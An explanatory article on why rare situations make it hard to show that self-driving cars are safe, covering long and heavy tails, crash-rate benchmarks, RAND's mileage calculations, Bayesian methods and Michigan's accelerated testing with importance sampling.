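# Rare situations and the accuracy that safety-critical AI needs, from self-driving cars to booking agents

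## Rare situations, failure rates and the long tail

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits, without needing a human driver. Taxis that use these systems now carry passengers in several American cities. Most situations they encounter are routine. The safety problem comes mostly from a very large number of situations that are each rare, some of which kill people when the system handles them wrongly. People have since raised the same worry about AI agents, programs that book flights or make payments for their users, though people disagree about how well the comparison with driving holds.

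A flagger, a road worker who directs traffic by hand, may wave cars through a junction beside roadworks while the traffic light is red. A driver who has never seen this will usually notice the bright jacket, the cones and the hole in the road, work out that the light no longer matters, and creep forward. Traffic law allows for this at least when a police officer is giving the directions. The Georgia Department of Driver Services, in *Traffic Signals and Signs*, tells drivers to obey signals except when an officer is directing traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how driverless cars deal with people in authority, lists the cues that human drivers use, including uniforms, gestures, flashing lights and eye contact.

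An automated driving system learns much of its behaviour from recorded examples, and in nearly all of them a red light means stop. Few examples show a flagger waving traffic through a red light, so the system has little to learn from. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman attributes the human advantage partly to a model of the world that extends beyond past experience, and partly to a sense that something is wrong, which makes people slow down while they think. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, believes that machine learning has no common sense and imitates it inconsistently.

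The published evidence on gestures is weaker than that verdict suggests. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested three AI models on clips of one actor making eight traffic gestures in a bare room. The models, all small enough to run without an internet connection, had to sort the clips into nine categories with no special training for the task. They scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. People scored only 0.70, so the clips were hard for them too, and much stronger models have appeared since. A later paper that uses the same clips, *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), judges vision alone too unreliable for reading a traffic director's gestures where safety depends on it, and proposes adding sound, such as whistles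 and sirens.

Commercial cars do better than that in some versions of the scene, but success in one version doesn't always carry over to another. Salon (2019) reported that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had released a video of its car stopping at a dead traffic light and waiting for a police officer's signal. Some years later, the news site Futurism described a Waymo car stuck in front of a construction worker who was waving it on with one arm while holding a stop sign in view.

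### How the system drives, and where

Tandon and colleagues describe the usual design as a chain. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data. Perception software finds and labels the objects in it. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. Planning software computes a path for the car that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and control software turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer designs train a single network to do most of this.

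The flagger can make the chain fail without any obvious malfunction. Perception correctly labels him a pedestrian, and prediction correctly forecasts that he will stay where he is. Planning then keeps the car stopped at the red light while the queue behind it grows.

When a system cannot continue safely, its fallback is to slow down, pull over if possible, stop, and switch on the hazard lights. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. Stopping this way lowers the chance of a collision, but a stationary car can still cause harm. Tandon and colleagues cite a driverless car in Austin, Texas, that reportedly stopped in the roadway near a fatal shooting in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance crew.

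Every system also has an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and places in which its makers allow it to drive. A company can avoid some rare situations by keeping its cars off motorways or out of snow, but it cannot avoid them all, because these limits describe the world only coarsely. A flagger may turn up on any street inside them. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the car supplier Bosch, argues that even a single junction has more combinations of lighting, weather, textures and road users than anyone could specify.

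### Long tails and heavy tails

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a significant share of what a system encounters. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles on average. It would then meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet about ten odd situations a year, but any particular kind only once in a thousand years on average.

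Now suppose engineers teach the car to perfectly handle 100 of the kinds, or 1% of the total. That leaves 9,900, so the car meets an oddity it can't handle every 1,010 miles instead of every 1,000.

A tail like this one is heavy, meaning that very rare kinds make up so much of the total that fixing the ones already seen removes little of the risk. Many writers, including Koopman, use "long tail" and "heavy tail" for the same thing, but a long tail need not be heavy. If a few dozen of the 10,000 kinds accounted for most of the encounters, fixing those few dozen would remove much of the risk. Mathematicians define a heavy tail more strictly, as one in which the probability of extreme events shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so it can never safely be treated as zero.

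In a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) considers a car that meets one dangerous surprise per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If the surprises come from 100 kinds, each turning up once per 100 million miles, the testers meet every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If they come from 100,000 kinds, each turning up once per 100 billion miles, the testers meet only about 1% of them. Even if they fix all of those perfectly, the car will still meet one surprise every 1.01 million miles.

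If a kind of surprise comes up once every *d* miles on average, and encounters are independent, the chance that *m* miles of testing miss it is e^(−*m*/*d*). With 100 kinds, *m*/*d* is 10 and the chance of missing any given one is about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 kinds, *m*/*d* is 0.01 and the chance is 99%. Halving the rate of surprises in the second case would require meeting half the kinds, which takes about 69 billion miles, roughly what all American motorists together drive in eight days. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could prevent a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from working, and that a car also needs some way to detect that it has met a surprise.

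Whether real roads resemble the harder case is an empirical question, and Koopman's own slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Some kinds of surprise are also more common than others, so early fixes should bring larger gains than later ones. The assumption that each fix cures only one kind is more doubtful. Machine learning is meant to generalise, so a network trained on many flaggers may also handle school crossing guards better, in which case 100 fixes would bring a gain of far more than 1%.

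Koopman notes, however, that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the problem it targets. He suspects that end-to-end networks make bad behavior harder to remove. Much therefore depends on how well a fix carries over to other situations, and counting miles won't measure that. He doesn't think companies must catch every rare case, only enough that people will accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, he expects robotaxis to depend on people who help remotely when the software's confidence is low.

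### What can be rare

Some rare situations involve unfamiliar objects. When electric scooters first appeared on the streets, they were missing from many image collections. Abrecht and colleagues point out that detection software would generally have labelled scooter riders as pedestrians, a label that poorly predicts their speed.

In other cases the objects are familiar but the road layout is strange. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 American cities into simulations and tested planning software on 2,201 of them. The planners were given a map and the true position of every object, so camera errors could not explain any failure. Planners that had learned from ordinary driving scored between 18 and 33 out of 100 when the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. The best performer, which combined a learned planner with hand-written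 rules, scored 57.5. The planners mainly failed to make the lane changes that the temporary layouts required, some of which crossed a double yellow line.

Behaviour can be rare too. Bossen and colleagues cite a finding that pedestrians signal explicitly to drivers, for example by waving, in only 2.7% of road crossings. Koopman gives the local example of students who sprint from a bus across heavy traffic a few minutes before class. Rare conditions include ice, flooding and oil on a dry road. A road that is damp after rain also counts as rare if the training data came only from fully wet and fully dry days.

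The hardest rare situations to list in advance are combinations, because each element may be common on its own. Koopman gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground and the person is leaning on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole up, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

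Rarity and difficulty are different properties. A sofa in the road is rare, but a car that brakes for any large obstacle will deal with it. School buses are common, yet Tech Brew (2026) reported that Waymo's cars were having trouble getting round them. Koopman therefore defines an edge case relative to the training data, not the world. A fleet that collected its data in summer will have no examples of heavy winter coats, however many people wear them in January. Severity also matters. Abrecht and colleagues use the standard definition of risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare fatal event can count as much as a frequent one that dents a bumper.

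### Nines, and what they are nines of

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, although the percentage barely changes. The Technium's *The March of Nines*, an essay prompted by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remarks on self-driving cars, gives electricity as an example: a supply that works 99.9% of the time is off for about a working day a year, and one that works 99.99% of the time is off for about an hour.

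An accuracy figure means little without a unit. If a driving system reads 99% of camera images correctly, and the camera takes 30 a second, it misreads one about every three seconds, but most of these errors do no harm because the next image corrects them. If the system is "99% accurate" per mile, it fails on average once every 100 miles. If it completes 99% of ten-mile trips, it fails on average once every 1,000 miles. The risk of failure also compounds with distance. A system with a 99% chance of getting through each mile has a 0.99^10, or about 90%, chance of completing a ten-mile trip.

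Russell Ong of the data-labelling company iMerit told Tech Brew that many executives would be satisfied with 99.9% accuracy, but that carmakers have learned they need closer to 99.997%. That is one failure in about 33,000. If that rate is per image, the system makes a mistake about every 18 minutes; if it is per mile, it fails once every 33,000 miles. Either rate also depends on what counts as a failure, since pausing too long at a green light and hitting a cyclist are both failures.

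### How seldom people crash

Human drivers are the obvious benchmark, and crash statistics at least have clear units. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, covers a year in which Americans drove 3,294 billion miles. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, adds an estimate that includes unreported crashes. Dividing the miles by the counts gives the following figures.

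| Type of crash, 2024 | Crashes | Miles per crash | Miles per vehicle involved | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including unreported | 13.1 million | 251,000 | 141,000 | National Safety Council |
| Police-reported | 6.18 million | 533,000 | 301,000 | NHTSA |
| Injury, no death | 1.68 million | 1.96 million | 1.07 million | NHTSA |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 90.8 million | 59.2 million | NHTSA |

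The two mileage columns differ because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The column for vehicles involved is the right comparison for a single car's record, and using the other can make a system look nearly twice as safe or as dangerous as it is. A car that crashed once in 33,000 miles would crash about nine times as often as the average vehicle is involved in a police-reported crash. Human drivers complete about 99.9999% of miles without an injury (six nines) and 99.999999% without a death (eight nines), which matches the estimates in The Technium.

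The human death rate against which self-driving cars are judged changes over time. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths that year at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, the second-lowest annual rate on record. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the agency estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The rate also varies by place, from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico in 2025, so a fair comparison needs similar roads. About 30% of the deaths in 2024 came in crashes where a driver was over the alcohol limit. Because the average includes those crashes, a machine that only matched it would be worse than a sober, attentive person.

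A crash rate also differs from an error rate. People often misjudge gaps and miss signs without crashing, usually because someone else brakes. A perception system's score on images therefore can't be compared directly with the eight nines. Crashes have to be compared with crashes, and at one death per 91 million miles, a fleet must drive very far before its own record on deaths means much.

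## RAND's calculation of how many miles would prove a car safe

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to show that it was safe. Their paper became the standard statement of the problem. As their benchmark for human drivers, they used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Human drivers would cause about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so a record of no deaths was almost no evidence that the cars were safe.

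### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has a probability *F* of killing someone in any given mile, and what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which for a very small *F* is nearly e^(−*Fn*). The tester wants a clean record so long that a car with rate *F* would be unlikely to achieve it. If such a car would get through *n* miles cleanly only 5% of the time, then a fleet that has done so gives 95% confidence that its true rate is below *F*. Writing *C* for the confidence, e^(−*Fn*) = 1 − *C*, and therefore

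*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3. Dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

The required distance depends on the confidence level chosen. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million.

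Cars that are safer than human drivers can also fail this test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After a single death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

The number of miles needed also depends on whether the fleet counts deaths or fatal crashes. RAND's benchmark is deaths per mile. A fleet that instead counted every fatal crash involving one of its cars would need to drive 177 million miles without such a crash to rule out a rate as high as the average vehicle's in 2024.

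### Measuring the rate, and beating human drivers

A large enough fleet will eventually kill someone, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. If the fleet has had *x* deaths, chance makes that count vary by about √*x*. The margin of error at 95% confidence, as a share of the rate, is then 1.96/√*x*. Setting this to 0.2 gives 96 deaths, which at the human death rate correspond to 8.8 billion miles of driving. Because the precision depends on the number of deaths, a safer fleet must drive farther to reach it.

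Now suppose a car really is 20% safer than people. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 54 people and the cars about 43. Chance makes the cars' count vary by about 6.6, and the gap of 11 is 1.645 times that, just enough for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. But the cars will have more than 43 deaths about half the time, and then they fail the test even though they are safer. Giving them an 80% chance of passing takes more miles:

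*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *a*))²

Here *h* is the human death rate, *a* is the car's, and the 0.842 raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%. The formula gives 11.3 billion miles, and 215 billion for a car only 5% safer than human drivers.

The table gives the distances for three benchmarks, with the time a hundred cars would take.

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
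|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the benchmark, if it has no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A 20% improvement on people, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

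How long it takes to drive the 275 million miles depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would cover them in six weeks. Waymo alone has since driven about 271 million driverless miles. RAND's numbers therefore mainly limit what anyone can prove about safety before releasing the cars.

### The assumptions, and what an update does to old miles

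The formulas hold only if the death rate stays constant, each mile is independent of the others, the software does not change, and the test roads resemble the roads where the cars will later drive. In practice, all four conditions are only approximately true. If a fleet never drives in snow, its mileage provides no evidence of how safe it is in snow. Failures can also come in runs, as when one storm causes many cars to fail on the same afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that consecutive failures raise the required mileage more than the same number of scattered failures.

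The human death rate used as the benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treat it as fixed to keep their mileage totals low, but they point out that the American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Accounting for that uncertainty would require even more miles.

Software updates cause the most trouble because companies make them so often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the strict rule that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that drove them, so every update sets the count back to zero. A company that updated its cars monthly would have to drive 275 million miles every month, which would take about 15,000 cars driving day and night. Although most updates presumably change little, an update that fixes one fault can introduce another, which miles driven before the update could not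 have revealed.

### Older results on very reliable software

Software engineers ran into this limit long before driverless cars existed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began thinking about the problem because some safety-critical systems were required to have less than one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing that at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence that a system meets requirements this strict.

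Someone who starts with no view about a system's failure rate, and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Engineers can't easily reduce the testing needed by adding a backup program and multiplying the two small failure rates. That calculation works only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do takes about as much testing as before.

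Cars face a milder version of this problem. At 25 mph, the human death rate is about one per 3.7 million hours, so matching human drivers is about 270 times less demanding than one failure in a billion hours. Some developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, which would mean about one death per 370 million hours, or 2.7 times the billion-hour rate.

### Counting events that happen more often

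Counting events more common than deaths would reduce the number of miles needed. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a post to a system safety mailing list, responded to the RAND paper by proposing to count crashes instead. Bishop read from RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal, whether a person or a computer is driving.

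He is right about the seat belts, but the argument also depends on driverless cars having the same mix of crashes as human drivers. By RAND's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes per death. If a driverless car crashed half as often, but each crash were three times as likely to kill, its death rate would be 50% higher than the human one. Counting injuries is a compromise, since they are closer to deaths than crashes are and still about 70 times more frequent than deaths.

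Near misses are even more common, and for years the most available record of them was disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found the models useful for planning tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against using such trends to judge safety. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and some dangers pass without anyone noticing. As the software improves, its supervisors may also pay less attention, so disengagements could fall partly because they are missing dangers. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements has a reason to discourage its drivers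 from intervening. A falling trend also describes past versions of the software, but the latest version is the one whose safety matters.

Testers can also seek out dangerous situations instead of waiting for them, on a test track or in simulations like those developed at the University of Michigan. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, find that neither this approach nor plain mileage is always better. They cite an old study of large IBM systems that found a similar heavy tail, with more than 60% of the faults being "5,000-year bugs" that each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Targeted tests may find many such bugs without making the system noticeably safer, whereas ordinary driving tends to expose the faults that come up most often. To turn results from chosen scenarios into a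 death rate, testers also need to know how often each scenario occurs on real roads.

### Giving credit for evidence from before the road

RAND's formula doesn't account for a car's design, its simulations or anything else its makers knew before it reached the road. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed a method that does, called conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst assigns a degree of belief to each possible death rate before the test, then updates these beliefs, known as the prior, with the results. With events this rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete set of beliefs about chances of one in a billion. The conservative method requires only a few beliefs that an analyst might be able to defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs,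 and the analyst uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe as human drivers, and it starts out 90% confident that the car meets a goal of being 100 times safer. If the car drives without causing a death, the least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate. The odds that the car is at least as safe as people start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, an increase by a factor of 19/9, or 2.11. If *p* is the human rate and *g* is the goal, *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by about e^((*p* − *g*)*n*). The company therefore needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An analyst who starts with only 10% confidence that the car meets the goal needs 476 million, considerably more than RAND's figure.

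The saving therefore comes entirely from the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and uses no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. That might support strong confidence about known hazards. It is harder to see how it could support 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than people, because much of the danger lies in situations nobody has listed, including some in which the backup would fail to detect that the car should stop.

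A death also greatly increases the number of miles the method requires. The least favourable prior then puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car, and because such a car would almost never kill anyone, the death is strong evidence against it. By the same formula, a company whose car killed one person after 69 million miles without a death would need roughly 1.5 billion more miles to restore its claim.

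The same approach can give old miles partial credit after an update. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the analyst is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no new miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. The requirement rises that far because the least favourable reading of the 20% doubt is that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is only as good as people, and no number of old miles can rule that out. The analyst has also replaced a strong belief about the goal with a weaker one about the update.

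More recent work also finds that safe driving in one set of conditions is only modest evidence of safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a city's winter and will now drive there in summer. In its example, if assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides when a car should intervene. It shows that if the monitor's log records failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be too optimistic. The paper also describes a proposal to release cars in stages, in which each period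 of safe driving by a small fleet justifies a somewhat larger one.

### The cost of waiting

While companies gather evidence, human drivers go on having fatal crashes. Kalra and her colleague David Groves tried to estimate what the delay costs in a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, document the model behind it, which is simple. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly automated cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether cars already sold can be upgraded, and how much safer ordinary cars become. In outline, the deaths in any year are

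miles driven × ((1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *a*)

where *s* is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and *h* and *a* are again the human and automated death rates. The model compares this total with a future that has no automated cars. It doesn't predict which assumptions will come true.

Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined. In one, cars 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, are 90% safer by 2035,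 and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years, saving 580,000 lives.

Hardly any of this gain comes from the first cars. If they drive 5% of miles and are 10% safer, they prevent 0.5% of deaths, about 185 a year out of 37,000. The large reductions in deaths come decades later, when cars that are 90% safer do most of the driving. The result therefore depends on the assumptions that an early release brings widespread use forward by years and that cars improve mainly by driving among the public. If companies could improve them nearly as fast through simulation and supervised testing, waiting would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

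Another reason for caution is that a car that crashes at the average human rate is, as Goodall (2021) puts it, "somewhere between drunk and sober". People also care about more than total deaths. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical case in which automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would call that safe. Kalra herself told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and that the right moment for release is probably somewhere between the two policies. When the report came out, her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that it did not influence the work.

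The hardest problem for the early-release policy is that a regulator could adopt the 10% rule but couldn't check from test driving on public roads whether a car met it. By the formula in Kalra's earlier paper, showing that a car is 10% safer than human drivers takes about 51 billion miles, which a hundred cars would need more than 2,000 years to drive. If the car were actually 10% worse than human drivers and did 5% of American driving, it would cause about 185 extra deaths a year. But a fleet that size would cover 51 billion miles in about four months, so a mistake of that size would show up in its record fairly soon, provided the company didn't change the software during that time.

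## The University of Michigan's method for testing cars on rare events

RAND's mileage totals assume that testers wait for dangerous events to happen by chance. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, engineers who worked together at the University of Michigan, helped develop a way to make these events common in a test while still estimating how often they would cause crashes in normal traffic. The method grew out of a problem in machine learning. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argue that dangerous events make up so little of driving data that a network has trouble learning from them, even when its makers collect a lot of data.

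### The curse of rarity

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates a correction for each, and applies the average, known as the gradient. If only one example in a million shows a dangerous event, most batches contain none. When a batch does contain one, random variation among the ordinary examples hides its effect on the average. The problem gets worse as the car becomes safer, because it gets into fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

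Liu and Feng find the problem in every part of a driving system. In perception, common objects can outnumber the rare ones that matter for safety by more than a million to one, while the usual ways of rebalancing training data handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. In prediction, a small error about a jaywalker's path makes the car either brake unnecessarily or fail to brake. Planning software that imitates human drivers has few examples of dangerous moments to learn from, and software that learns by trial and error gets a very noisy training signal. In testing, dangerous events are so rare that RAND estimated cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety.

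The formal definition compares two ways of computing the gradient. Let *B* be the set of dangerous examples. Liu and Feng assume that the corrections from ordinary examples average out to zero, so they add noise but no information. A training program could then replace all of them with zeros and still get the right gradient on average. They define the rarity of the dangerous examples as

*r* = −log₁₀ P(*B*)

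and prove that the variance of the gradient, a measure of its noise, satisfies

Var(all examples) ≥ 10^*r* × Var(dangerous examples only)

If one example in a million is dangerous, *r* is 6, and ordinary training needs at least a million times as many examples to get an equally steady gradient. Liu and Feng describe the noise as growing exponentially with rarity, but because *r* is a logarithm, this means only that making the dangerous examples ten times rarer multiplies that factor by ten.

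The proof also assumes that ordinary and dangerous examples produce corrections of about the same size, which is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random. The assumption that ordinary examples teach nothing suits some tasks better than others. A car learning to drive learns from them how to stay in its lane, but Liu and Feng's illustration is a program learning to cause accidents in a simulator, which learns almost nothing from ordinary driving. In a 2022 version of the paper, they note that even this program needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can compare what led to a crash with what avoided one.

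Liu and Feng conclude that it doesn't matter whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail. Only the total probability of danger appears in their formula, so the noise in training would be the same for Koopman's 100 kinds of surprise as for his 100,000. The number of kinds still affects how much each fix achieves.

### Importance sampling

Statisticians have long had a technique for estimating the probability of rare events, called importance sampling. The tester makes the rare event frequent and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a simulated run *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in normal traffic, and the tester draws *n* runs from a different distribution, *q*. Then

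crash probability ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *c*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

where *c* is 1 if the car crashes in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio *p*/*q* is the run's weight.

Suppose another driver swerves into the car's lane at the last moment once in a million runs, and the car crashes in half of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash probability is 0.5 in a million. The tester makes the swerve happen once in 100 runs, so each swerve gets a weight of 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand. Ten thousand runs then produce about 100 swerves and 50 crashes. Multiplying 50 by the weight gives 0.005, and dividing that by the 10,000 runs gives 0.5 in a million, which matches the true probability. Without the technique, it would take about 100 million runs to see 50 crashes.

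The estimate is right on average only if *q* gives some chance to every run that could happen in traffic and end in a crash. Long runs are also a problem because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its moments. If the ratio were 0.9 at each of 300 moments, the weight would be about 2 in 100 trillion, and a few runs with much larger weights would dominate the result. The Michigan researchers avoid this by letting nearly all the surrounding cars behave naturally nearly all the time, which keeps the ratio at exactly 1 for most moments.

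### Teaching traffic to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to pick the moments when another car should do something dangerous (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). They started with a traffic model based on large recordings of ordinary driving. A car in the model can change lanes to either side or brake or accelerate at one of 31 levels, and every tenth of a second the model gives each of these moves a probability.

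The network learned by reinforcement, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Crashes are so rare that nearly all attempts would have received no reward. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when no move by another car would noticeably change the chance of a crash within about a second, and joined the rest together. Mcity, the university's test facility, gives a driver running a red light as an example of a moment that is kept.

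In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned a reward whenever the car under test crashed. Filtering the training data removed 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all moments. The network learned from the remaining data to cause crashes, in one case by having three cars box in the car under test. The same kind of network trained on all the data made no progress.

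The network had to make the crash-rate estimate precise, not just cause as many crashes as possible, so its reward in the main experiment depended on the estimate's variance. At each critical moment, the network set only the probability that the most threatening car would make a dangerous move. During training, the researchers collected data with this probability fixed at 1%. When they instead let the network learn from data collected using the probabilities it chose, it gradually moved away from crashes that were hard to evaluate, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

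The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
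| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 310 runs with the trained traffic, compared with once in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. To check the weighting, Feng and colleagues also simulated about 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. The weighted results agreed with the ordinary ones on the overall crash rate, the rate of each type of crash, and the speed of impact.

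The track results are harder to interpret. The car was a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, but the surrounding cars were simulated. The test equipment sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio, so its sensors didn't have to detect them. The researchers also simplified the traffic model, because the full version would still have required around 10,000 laps. The speed-ups on the tracks therefore can't be compared with those in simulation.

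### Dangers missing from the traffic model

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with unaccelerated simulation of the same traffic. Whether they agree with real roads depends on the traffic model. If the model makes last-moment swerves ten times rarer than they are, the estimated rate of crashes from swerves will be about ten times too low. If the model leaves out a kind of event, *p* is zero and so is the weight, however often the tester stages it. The 2023 work mainly modelled moving vehicles and the shape of the road. It left conditions such as weather for later and couldn't simulate events such as a flagger waving cars through a red light.

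*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later simulator from the same group that adds roadworks, cyclists and pedestrians. Its designers define each danger by a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a car that comes within 20 metres of another moving at least 5 metres per second slower may run into the back of it. The "unknown" dangers that the simulator uncovers are sequences of these predefined dangers that nobody scripted. In one, a car cut in front of an Autoware car, which braked to a halt and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it.

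*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares the simulated human drivers with real ones. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The rates agree partly because the simulator's developers use crash statistics to set how often each danger occurs.

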